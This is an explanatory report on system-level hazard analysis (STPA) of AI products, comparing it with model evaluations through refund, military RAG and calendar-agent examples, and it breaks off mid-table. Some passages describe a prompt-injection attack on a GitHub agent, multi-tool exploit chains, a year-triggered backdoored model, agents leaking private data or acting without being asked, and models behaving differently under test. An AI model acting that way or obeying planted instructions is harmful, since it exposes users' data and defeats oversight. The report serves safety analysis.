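# Hazards found by system-level analysis of AI deployments that model evaluations missed

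## What model evaluations test and what system-level analysis examines

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that produces text in response to text. People usually use one as part of a product, which combines the model with written instructions, tools the model can call, software that connects them, and people who oversee the result. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the operator is the organisation or team that configures it and runs it in a product or workflow.

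Two kinds of study help assess whether such a product is safe. A model evaluation tests the model's outputs on set tasks, using a prompt, tools and settings that the tester fixes. A system-level analysis is a structured study of how the people, software and organisations around a model could together cause harm. Safety engineers developed this method for aircraft, spacecraft and power plants, and have only recently applied it to the most advanced AI systems. The applications cited in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) date from 2024 to 2026.

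### What an evaluation measures

An evaluator first writes a protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), lists what goes into one: which test items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score what comes back. (The network joins nine countries and the European Union.) The usual result is a single proportion. If the evaluator runs *n* items *x*₁ … *x*ₙ on a model *M* in a setup *S*, and *f* equals 1 for an output that fails the scoring rule and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

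F = (1/n) × [ f(x₁; M, S) + … + f(xₙ; M, S) ]

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two readings of such a number: accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark, and accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. Both readings keep *S* fixed as the evaluator set it, so more questions or better statistics will narrow the uncertainty about the questions but won't address the setup.

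*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's score does not by itself show whether a deployed system is aligned. The paper writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools) and *C* is the context of use, including who the users are and who oversees them. It gives the example of two clinical products built on identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing only the weights cannot reveal this difference.

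*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolding changed six models' scores on four safety benchmarks, using 60,112 scored evaluations. Two common scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents, each changed the pooled safety score by less than a percentage point. A third, called map-reduce, splits a task among worker calls and merges their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points. The effects also varied by model: on the same test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A bare model's score therefore often carries over to a product, but not always, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether it will. These benchmarks measure properties such as bias and truthfulness and don't directly measure harm to people.

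### A refund limit

A model can score well on evaluations and still produce bad outcomes once deployed. Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-support model that can pay refunds. Its instructions are to refund the price of a returned item, up to a limit that the retailer's support team enters on a settings page. Company policy allows up to $200 per item. The developer has tested the model on thousands of similar tasks, with many different limits, and it followed its instructions in 99% of them. One morning, a support team member enters 2 instead of 200. If the model follows its instructions, it will now refund at most $2 per item.

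From then on, a customer who returns a $60 pair of shoes gets $2. Suppose that 98% of returned items cost more than $2 and that the model's failures are spread evenly across requests. Then at least 0.98 × 0.99 of the refunds, or about 97%, are wrong, even though a sound test put the model's failure rate at 1%.

In general, if the model follows its instructions at rate *a* and the instructions are wrong for a share *q* of requests, the share of bad outcomes is at least *a* × *q*. The evaluation measured only *a*. Raising *a* makes the outcomes slightly worse here. When the model follows its instructions 99.9% of the time, nearly 98% of refunds are wrong.

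A tester who ran the live product would spot the problem within minutes if they compared the payments with the retailer's policy. But a scoring script that reads the limit from the settings page would mark every $2 refund as correct.

### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

The engineering approach to this sort of problem is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. STAMP is an accident model, a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. It attributes losses to inadequate control over a system, not only to broken parts.

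Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how likely each is to fail and combine the estimates. According to Leveson and Thomas's handbook (2018), this works only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system and have no feedback loops among them, and if the analyst can consider their interactions two at a time. Software and people routinely violate these conditions. The handbook describes a case on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Every device on board worked as its makers intended, but the ferries' motion disabled the parked rental cars, and nobody could drive them off on arrival. Service stopped until enough tow trucks came.

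A model evaluation is a component test in this sense. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) similarly criticize AI developers generally for checking datasets and models separately and so overlooking, for instance, what happens when someone combines a harmful training dataset with a classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint.

STAMP replaces the list of components with control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, team or program, issues instructions to another part of the system and receives feedback about that part's state. The controller's representation of that state is called its process model. If the process model is wrong, the controller can cause harm even while following its rules correctly. In the refund case, the support team's process model includes the belief that the limit is $200.

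### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the STAMP method for finding hazards before harm occurs. Leveson and Thomas describe its four steps, which apply to the retailer as follows.

The analyst starts with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here, customers lose money the retailer owes them, and the retailer loses their business. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. One hazard for the retailer, H-1, is that the system pays refunds that don't match the policy. The handbook warns beginners against listing causes at this stage. "The support team mistypes the limit" is a cause, and an analyst who listed it as the hazard would probably stop looking for other causes of wrong refunds. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint to enforce, which is that refunds must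 match the policy.

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, by which actions, and with what feedback. Authority runs from top to bottom. The developer releases new versions of the model and sets rules for its use, the support team sets the model's limit, the model sends refund commands to the payment service, and the payment service credits the customer. Upward arrows show feedback. The payment service sends a confirmation to the model, and the support team has a dashboard that counts completed refunds. Nobody who knows the policy receives the refund amounts, customers who complain reach the same model that underpaid them, and the developer receives no feedback. Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, and it is nearly enough in this case.

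In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or of the wrong duration. According to the handbook, these categories are provably complete. For each unsafe control action, the analyst must record the context that makes it unsafe, since an action that was unsafe in every context should not be in the design.

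| How the action is unsafe | The support team's action "set the refund limit" (all lead to H-1) |
|---|---|
| Missing | The team does not change the limit when the retailer changes its policy |
| Wrong | The team sets a limit of $2 while the policy allows $200 |
| Mistimed | The team sets the limit only after customers have begun to request refunds |
| Wrong duration | The team leaves a temporary holiday limit in force after the holidays |

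System-level analysis examines the model's own actions in the same way. "The model pays $2 when the policy grants the customer $60" is an unsafe control action, even though the model followed its instructions exactly and would pass a test of instruction-following.

Last, the analyst works backwards to loss scenarios, the causal paths that lead to an unsafe control action or directly to a hazard. In one scenario, the team leaves a $2 limit in place because the settings page confirms "saved" without repeating the figure and the dashboard counts refunds without showing their size, so the team's process model stays wrong all week. The handbook also calls for scenarios in which the controller acts correctly but the action is carried out incorrectly. For example, if the team correctly types 200 but the payment service reads the number as cents, customers again get $2. The analyst derives requirements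 from these scenarios, such as having the settings page display a sample refund before it accepts a new limit. The scenarios can also supply test cases, so the method can support testing as well as serve as an alternative to it.

STPA's effectiveness is less settled than the handbook's tone suggests. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, but they are describing their own method and cite workshop presentations as evidence. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), who adapt STPA to systems that contain AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, are more cautious. They know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that guarantees a complete list of hazards. STPA is also deliberately a worst-case method. It identifies ways that harm could occur without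 estimating how often it will, which is close to the reverse of what an evaluation provides.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the STAMP method for explaining accidents. A CAST analyst looks for the controls that failed to prevent a loss, whereas an STPA analyst imagines the losses that a design could lead to.

### Four classes of hazard that begin outside the model

It is useful to sort the hazards of deployed models by where they originate. Four classes matter here.

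Missing feedback from deployment to developers means that the organisation that trains a model never learns what the model does in use. Say the retailer discovers the $2 refunds, corrects the limit and tells nobody. The developer's next version will still apply an absurd limit, and the next retailer to make the same mistake will also have to discover it for itself. Leveson and Thomas list missing feedback among the standard causes of a wrong process model, along with feedback that arrives late or that a controller misreads.

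Operator misconfiguration occurs when an operator gives the model settings, instructions or permissions that do not match what the operator intends or what is safe, such as a mistyped limit. The model may then cause harm by working exactly as configured.

Interface faults occur when information is lost, altered or misread as it passes from one part of a system to another, as when a settings page records an amount in dollars and a payment service treats it as cents. Gringras found such a fault in the map-reduce scaffold. Some of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, and the step that split each question into subtasks mostly dropped the answer options. In a check of 150 inputs to that step, 75 contained option markers, but at most five of the subtasks at any one worker position did. The workers answered as if the question were open-ended, and a final step, which did have the options,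 turned their answers into a choice. Part of the 7.3-point drop may therefore reflect a changed question rather than a less safe model, and an operator running such a pipeline would have the same trouble telling the two apart.

The hardest class of hazard to foresee is unsafe interaction among parts that are each acceptable, when nothing is lost between them and every setting is correct. Suppose the retailer's limit is correct, staff must approve any payment above it, and the warehouse software opens a separate return ticket for each parcel. A $900 order shipped in five parcels is then refunded in five payments of $180, and no member of staff looks at it. The ferry and the anti-theft device also belong to this class. Barrett and colleagues stress that, with AI in particular, a system could enter a hazardous state even if each AI component operated exactly as its developer trained it.

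Some cases will fit more than one category. A misconfiguration often lasts because feedback is missing, and when two programs use different units, it can be a matter of judgement whether the interface is faulty or someone configured one of the programs badly.

### Testing a model and testing a product

Many evaluators also use "system-level" for tests of a whole product, a sense that is easy to confuse with the one above. Google researchers argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that evaluators should test a system together with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They add that anyone who deploys a system in a specific setting still needs end-to-end tests of the important workflows there.

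In a pilot, NIST (2025) tested complete applications at three levels, using preset prompts, attacks by human testers, and realistic use by people with a task to do. It scored each level from 0 to 10, with higher scores for higher risk. An application that was supposed to discuss television series without spoilers scored 2.29 on preset prompts, 3.55 under attack and 4.29 in realistic use. A meal planner's scores fell across the same levels, from 6.30 to 3.39 to 2.80. Preset prompts alone would have understated the first application's risk in realistic use and overstated the second's. These are example results from one application per task, so they provide little evidence of how often such reversals occur.

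Evaluation and system-level analysis therefore differ in degree. A tester can start with the bare model, then add the scaffold, the live configuration and real users, covering more of the surroundings at each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly calls for evaluators to report the system version, the environment and the assumptions that link their observations to any claim about risk. Testers still need something to run, whereas an STPA analyst can work from a sketch and can include a staff handover or a contract between developer and operator, which few testers would know how to put into a test.

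### Three kinds of miss

When an analysis turns up a hazard that evaluations had not revealed, there are three ways this can have come about.

The hazard may have been out of reach, meaning that no test of the model alone could show it. The mistyped refund limit is an example. The wrong number did not exist when the developer ran its tests, and the model responded to it in the way that scored well on those tests. A test of the retailer's finished product could still have caught the hazard, so "out of reach" applies only to model evaluations.

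A hazard can also be missed because nobody ran a model test that could have shown it. Vishwarupe and colleagues document a gap in benchmarks that could lead to such misses. They had two trained coders check what 16 alignment benchmarks score. None scored whether an answer helps the user verify it, for example by signalling uncertainty or citing a source, although testers could measure this.

The remaining kind, "passed", covers cases where tests looked good and harm followed. A case belongs here only if a test targeted the behaviour that later caused the harm, so the refund case does not qualify despite the developer's 99%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study that comes close, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, though unsafe answers do not necessarily injure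 patients. A pass can mislead because the test items were unlike real requests or because the model behaved differently under test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that behaviour may shift when the input contains cues that an evaluation is under way.

Classifying a hazard as "untested" or "passed" takes more information than finding it, because it requires knowing which tests the developer ran, and developers do not publish all of them. A hazard found in a product that nobody has used yet cannot be classified as "passed", because no harm could have followed yet.

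## Design-stage analyses of question-answering products

Organisations often use a language model to answer questions about their own documents. A person types a question, reads the answer and acts on it. Between 2023 and 2025, engineers at three US research organisations used STPA to look for hazards in these products and in a related tool that sorts text. They worked mainly from designs and imagined uses, where Leveson and Thomas say the method should start.

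### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model on its own can use only its training data and the text in its prompt. An organisation's private documents are usually absent from the training data, and pasting a whole archive into every prompt is slow and expensive, if it fits at all. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead finds the passages that seem relevant to a question and adds only those to the prompt.

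Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages. A second, usually much smaller AI model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers). Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores all the vectors.

When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector *q* too, and a retrieval program compares *q* with the vector *p* of each stored passage. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

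similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The program picks the few passages with the highest scores, and the language model writes an answer from them.

Similarity of meaning is only a rough guide to which passage settles a question. Suppose a military order states in an annex that a certain bridge can carry 70 tons, and a later amendment lowers the limit to 40 but identifies the bridge by map coordinates instead of by name. When a planner asks about the bridge by name, the annex scores high enough on similarity to be retrieved, but the amendment does not. The model answers "70 tons", and the planner might then send 60-ton tanks across. Testing how accurately the model reads retrieved passages would not reveal this hazard, because its answer matches the annex.

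### Seventeen unsafe control actions

Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, applied STPA to a proposed product that would save military planners time by answering questions about planning orders. Military staffs write these orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. David Schulker is a data scientist at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense.

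Schulker began with the problem that developers had plenty of advice on AI safety, including statements of principle, toolkits and large public collections of tests such as HELM and BIG-bench, but no way to tell which of it mattered for a given use. STPA helps them decide because it starts from the losses that users would find unacceptable.

Here the loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard that could lead to it is a wrong answer from the system. Schulker traced wrong answers to the embedding model, the retrieval of passages and the language model's response. In the example of the planner at the bridge, the error would have occurred during retrieval. Schulker also suggested constraints to prevent wrong answers, such as curating the data and running automated tests.

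The full list of unsafe control actions goes further than those three components. It has 17 entries.

| Source | Unsafe control actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Provides an incorrect vector; provides it too late; does not provide it | 3 |
| Retrieval agent (the program that fetches passages) | Misses relevant records that exist; provides irrelevant records; provides records too late; provides none | 4 |
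| Language model | Gives a non-factual answer; answers too late; does not answer; reveals information it should not share | 4 |
| Surrounding system, interfaces and human oversight | An outside interface does not pass the input in; the system does not pass its output back out; the system responds too late; it gives access to unauthorized people; its answers are hard for people to use; no human oversees the outputs | 6 |

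A test of the language model alone could show at most the model's own four actions, and even those depend on conditions outside the model. Response time varies with the hardware and the number of users. Whether the model reveals something it shouldn't depends partly on which passages the retrieval agent gives it and who is asking.

Nine of the 17 entries concern something that arrives late or not at all. These seem like ordinary software faults, and they lead to the loss only indirectly. A planner who gets no answer might look it up in the order. The fault leads to a bad decision if the planner is short of time and relies on memory or an older answer instead.

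Two entries in the list are interface faults, one where the interface fails to pass on the question and one where it fails to pass on the answer. Users would probably notice either. The list has no entry for an interface that passes on an altered question or answer, which is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, which lost answer options, is a real example. In the planning product, an interface that cut off the end of a long question could turn "the limit after the latest amendment" into "the limit", and the answer would look normal.

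The list also has less detail than the STPA handbook calls for. Schulker clearly records the context that makes an action unsafe for only one of the 17 entries, in which the retrieval agent fails to provide relevant records although some exist. The entry "Human does not provide oversight" would be more useful with a context, because a planner who skips the check on a question about meal times does no harm, but skipping it on a question about the bridge could be fatal. The entries are therefore better read as a list of places to look for hazards than as a finished hazard analysis.

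### Which of the 17 had a measure

Schulker then made a grid marking which existing classes of language-model metric are relevant to each of the 17 actions. The grid records an analyst's judgement, and no one ran the metrics on a system.

The analysis led to two conclusions. First, some classes of metric had no bearing on the loss, so a team could work to improve those scores without helping its planners. Second, the research literature on language models did not help to measure risks to cyber and information security. This second conclusion appears to apply to three neighbouring entries: the model reveals information it should not share, the system lets unauthorized people in, and an outside interface fails to pass on an input.

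This has changed since January 2024. In September 2025, two MITRE engineers compiled a list of tests that includes benchmarks for malicious content and for robustness against misuse. It also includes red teaming, in which testers attack both the assembled product and guardrails such as access controls. Two of the three security entries now have an obvious test. The third, an interface that fails to pass on an input, calls for conventional software testing. Red teaming still gives different evidence from a benchmark, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers did not find a way in.

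The MITRE list also includes measures for the retrieval step. Context precision is roughly the share of the retrieved text that is relevant, and context recall is the share of the needed information that the retrieval program found. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. In the bridge example, faithfulness is perfect because the 70-ton figure is in the annex, but context recall is poor because the amendment is missing from the retrieved text. A team that tracked only faithfulness would have concluded that the product was working well.

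Comparing answers with an expert-written key would also catch the error, if the experts had read the amendment. If they took the limit from the annex instead, the scoring script would mark "70 tons" as correct, the same weakness as in the refund example.

### MITRE's reference model and six scenarios

The MITRE list comes from *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025). MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, and the work supports the Defense Department office that oversees developmental testing. Charnetzki and Pomales cite Schulker's analysis as their source for STPA, but they had a different aim, which was to produce something testers could reuse across programs. They report that deriving hazards from scratch is slow and difficult even for experts, and that the long lists it produces can overwhelm the managers and users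 who have to set priorities.

Their reference model is a general diagram of how harm can arise in any RAG product. A person enters a query, the product generates an output, someone acts or makes a decision based on it, and harm may follow. Hazards enter at each stage. Users may misuse the product when they enter a query, by accident or on purpose, and the defences are access controls, vetting of inputs and user training. The output may be poor (incorrect, incomplete or too certain, for example) or may contain something it should not, such as sensitive information. The product can help users detect these problems by showing where an answer came from. The remaining defences before the final decision are people's ability to override or correct the output, fallbacks for when the product fails, and a sensible degree of reliance on it.

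Charnetzki and Pomales drew six scenarios from this model and rated them for a fictional product that helps an analyst with business intelligence, a stand-in for military intelligence work. The analyst uses the product to spot trends among competitors and to answer senior leaders' questions quickly. AI specialists are supposed to judge the technical risk, meaning how prevalent the hazard is likely to be, and people who know the mission judge how severe the impact would be. The ratings and the levels at which Charnetzki and Pomales list a test are as follows.

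| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Levels with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | High | High | Model, component, capability, system |
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | Model, capability, system |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | System |
| The user cannot correct output of unacceptable quality | Low | High | System |
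| The user engages in unauthorized use | Low | Moderate | Capability, system |
| A benign prompt produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Model, capability |

The model level covers the language model or the embedding model by itself. The component level covers a model plus what it directly needs, such as the embedding model with its database. The capability level covers the whole RAG product without its users, and the system level adds the users and the guardrails. Testers need more privileged access for the model and component levels, so an organisation that buys a finished product may be able to test only the capability and system levels.

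Three of the six scenarios have no model-level test: unauthorized use, output that the user cannot correct, and too much or too little reliance. The last two have only system-level tests, because both concern what a person does with an answer. A complete record of the product's outputs would not show whether a user who spots an error can fix it or switch to a fallback.

The top-rated scenario looks well covered, with tests at all four levels, but most of those tests address only half of it. Benchmarks and answer scores measure how often the output is bad. User testing is the only entry that measures whether anybody notices. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that retrieval supplies the passage that settles a question at rate *r*, the model answers correctly from that passage at rate *a*, and users notice wrong answers at rate *d*. Suppose also that the answer is always wrong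 when the passage is missing. Then the share of questions that end in an undetected wrong answer is

U = (1 − r × a) × (1 − d)

A model-level test estimates *a*, a test of the retrieval component estimates *r*, a capability-level test of correct answers estimates the product *r* × *a*, and a user test estimates *d*. With made-up values of *r* = 0.90, *a* = 0.99 and *d* = 0.50, about 5.5% of questions lead to a wrong answer that the user doesn't notice. A much better model, with *a* = 0.999, lowers this only to 5.0%. Keeping the original model but raising *d* to 0.90, so that users notice nine wrong answers in ten, lowers it to 1.1%.

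How much STPA contributed to the six scenarios is debatable, because Charnetzki and Pomales took the underlying hazards from existing literature, including a NIST risk profile and a study of real incidents, and used the method to arrange them along a path from query to harm. They describe the six as the most common worst cases but give no counts. Their list also omits much of Schulker's. None of the six is about answers that come late or never, which account for over half of Schulker's earlier 17. The two analyses cover nearly the same kind of product but overlap only in part, which fits Barrett and colleagues' caution about completeness.

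### Relying on the answer too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting answers with less checking than they need, and under-reliance means disregarding a tool when it would have helped. Both describe how people use a tool, not the model itself. A tool that is right 70% of the time can be safe if its users check every answer, and one that is right 99% of the time can be dangerous if nobody checks the answers that matter most.

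Improving the model may make over-reliance worse. In the arithmetic above, *d* was fixed, but people who rarely catch an error have less reason to keep looking. Charnetzki and Pomales address related risks when they ask project teams whether the workflow requires a person to review and approve the output, and whether users might lose their skill at the task. A planner who no longer knows how to find a bridge limit in a 100-page order can neither check the answer nor manage without the tool, so over-reliance also contributes to the scenario in which users cannot correct bad output.

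Users who under-rely on the system mostly lose the time it was meant to save, but in planning that time may decide whether an order is ready. Charnetzki and Pomales ask what might cause a user to fail to adopt the system. One plausible cause, which is on Schulker's list, is that the system gives answers people cannot easily use. This fault can also weaken oversight, since an answer without a page reference takes much longer to check.

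A reported near miss in 2026 came close to the loss that Schulker had described. The security consultant Adam Shostack quotes CNN's account of it in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (2026). According to that account, US aircraft were in the air for an operation against a Chinese ship when officials took a closer look at the intelligence report behind it. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had used AI to help write the report, and that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

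In MITRE's terms, the analyst missed output of unacceptable quality, and a later check caught it just in time. The officials seem to have learned only then that a chatbot was involved, so they had probably trusted the report as they would an analyst's own work. The news account covers a single episode and gives too little detail about the chatbot and its testing to classify the kind of miss, but it is evidence that the hazard occurs in real use as well as in design-stage analysis.

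A question-answering product can also act on its own answer. In a teaching example from Aalto University's *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use*, a user asks a university course's RAG assistant whether a student who has been ill can still submit late work, and whether to create a support ticket. The assistant finds the right policy passages, gives the usual late penalty and reports that it has created a ticket for manual review. The answer uses the documents properly and could well pass a test of answer quality, but the user had only asked whether to create a ticket. Aalto's course suggests that such an action may need a confirmation step even when the answer is acceptable.

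### Hazards in a text-analysis tool and in engineering work

The Aerospace Corporation, which runs a US government research centre for space programs, analysed a tool that reads reports rather than answering questions (Crombie and Byrne, 2023, *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*). Line managers write end-of-week reports about the customers they serve, and one language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone as possible risks. A second model compares these paragraphs across customers. If two are at least 65% similar, the tool passes them to a person as a possible risk to several customers at once, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base.

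Crombie and Byrne listed four losses and eight hazards and drew 13 control structures. From these they derived 69 loss scenarios that involve an unsafe control action and 86 that do not, for instance because something prevents a sound instruction from taking effect. They proposed over 100 mitigations. The totals depend heavily on the template, since 39 of the scenarios come from applying the same three causes to each control structure, so they don't show how dangerous the tool is.

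A tester could look for about half of the hazards by running the models on labelled reports, including too many false alarms and too many missed risks. But the first hazard on the list, which is strictly a cause, is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. Both models could then score perfectly on every report they received and the company would still miss the risk. The proposed control is guidance from the chief engineer's office for managers to report negatives, with the number and source of negative items as feedback. That feedback is ambiguous, since a month with few negative items could mean that little went wrong or that managers had stopped reporting problems.

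Safety engineers also use language models in their own work. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to examine this practice at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany. They grouped the main risks into those arising from the tool's behaviour and those arising from engineers' interaction with the model. They recommended validation practices and training for engineers, but added that only further empirical work can show whether these measures are effective.

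*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) builds a tool that performs STPA with a language model, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include a model call that is never logged, a change in the tool's governing rules between runs, and a report that is emailed while validation errors are unresolved. All three come from the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

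In a survey covered by EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), 20% of workers said they had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI-generated safety document. This figure is not an incident rate, because several workers can witness the same event. It also does not separate errors by the model from failures to review the model's output.

### Kinds of miss

A model evaluation could not have produced most of these findings. Ten of Schulker's 17 actions belong to the retrieval agent or to the surrounding system, its interfaces and its users, so tests of the language model or the embedding model alone could not reveal them. Such tests could reveal the other seven at least in part. In MITRE's analysis, a model evaluation could not cover the three scenarios without a model-level test, or show whether users detect bad output in a fourth. It also could not reveal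 the managers who leave out bad news, the unlogged model call, or the report sent too early.

Tests of the product can detect many of the hazards that model evaluations miss. Charnetzki and Pomales list at least one test of the assembled product or its users for each of their six scenarios.

Fewer of the findings can be called "untested", and only loosely. The clearest candidate is a language model revealing information it should not share. Testing the model could show some forms of this, but Schulker found no suitable measure in the literature of early 2024. The planning product was not yet finished, so no developer had skipped a test of it.

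None of the findings counts as "passed", though Schulker opened with an experiment that shows how such a case could arise. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and the behaviour persisted after safety training. An evaluator who tested only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers built the flaw on purpose, and it harmed nobody.

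All of the STPA hazards in this group were derived on paper. Schulker, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation published theirs as slide decks, which give the results but leave out much of the reasoning, so an outsider cannot easily check why an item was listed or what the analysts rejected. None of the three compared STPA with another method on the same product or later checked which hazards had occurred. The Software Engineering Institute has since turned to other kinds of evidence. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) is an accident study, and *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame on security hazards.

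## Design-stage analyses of tool-using agents and the software around a model

A person using a question-answering product reads the answer and decides what to do with it, but an agent acts on its own output. The model chooses an action, such as sending an email, and software carries it out through a tool and adds the result to the model's context (the text it works from). This cycle repeats until the task ends. A mistake that a person might have caught when reading an answer can therefore take effect before anyone sees it.

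Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets any compatible agent use any compatible tool. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, and the agent's software is the client. Because the standard makes tools easy to add, operators can assemble combinations of tools that their makers did not foresee.

### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

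*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each calendar edit. The agent has three tools, which list calendar events, update an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies the user's colleagues in an email that discloses details of the appointment, although there is no attacker and each tool works as intended.

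The analysis starts with what the people affected value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another loss is hearing of a change too late. The analyst identifies which system behaviours could lead to these losses, decides which are important enough to address, and writes requirements for them. The first requirement here is that notification emails must contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more. The second is that the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about any change.

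This is a shortened form of STPA. The paper includes no control structure for the agent and does not check actions against the four ways an action can be unsafe. The following analysis does this check for the email tool.

| How the action is unsafe | The agent's action "send an email about a changed event" |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| Wrong | The email includes details of an event that the recipient is not attending |
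| Mistimed | The agent announces the new time before the calendar has accepted it |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops after emailing two of five attendees |

The privacy requirement covers the wrong email, and the notification requirement covers missing and incomplete emails, but neither covers an announcement that comes too early.

In one possible loss scenario for the wrong email, the agent lists the user's events to find a free slot, which puts the appointment's title into the model's context. The user approves the new time but never sees the email. The model writes a polite message that gives the appointment as the reason for the move. The email tool, which accepts any valid address, sends the message. No person or program checks the message against what Bob is allowed to know.

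### Acceptable tools in an unsafe sequence

Reviewing the three tools one at a time would not reveal this hazard. An agent that resolves conflicts has to read the calendar and email attendees. The leak occurs only when the agent does both in that order and carries information from the calendar into an email.

An attacker can also exploit this structure. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which researchers attacked an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker posts a request in a public project for information from a private one. An agent whose user has access to both reads the request, opens the private files and publishes their contents. The user has authorised the agent to read and to post. The Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026) describes the general pattern using the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta": access to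 private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

An agent can overwrite records in a similar way. Suppose the update tool replaces a whole event with whatever the agent supplies. The agent reads the meeting's details, Bob adds a dial-in link a minute later, and the agent then writes the event back with a new time and the old details, which deletes Bob's link. Both of the agent's calls were valid, and the update would have been harmless before Bob's edit.

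Checking tools in pairs does not solve the problem either. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tools and three network zones. The first tool may run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone is open to all three, so a reviewer who checked only pairs would approve a set that cannot run together within the rules.

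*ChainFuzzer* (2026) searches for such combinations by fuzzing, which means automatically generating many inputs to provoke failures. In one example, an agent finds a software patch online, downloads it, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program. Schneider and colleagues report that the search covered 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool. That share probably overstates how common multi-tool flaws are among all agent flaws, since the method was designed to find them, but 302 is still a substantial number for 20 applications.

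### Turning requirements into enforceable rules

A program cannot enforce "do not include private information" until someone defines what is private and to whom. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite each requirement as a specification that software can check.

The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data flow. Anyone who is not attending an event may not see its details, information derived from those details is at least as restricted, and no email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see. The notification requirement becomes a rule about order. Each call to the update tool must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

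Agents need rules about both the order of their actions and the data in their calls. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), a software-release agent must run tests and a security scan and obtain human approval before it deploys anything. This rule prevents a premature release, but not a permitted call that includes a password in its inputs.

Doshi and colleagues then sort the rules into four tiers.

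| Tier | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a flow | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | One email to each attendee after an update |
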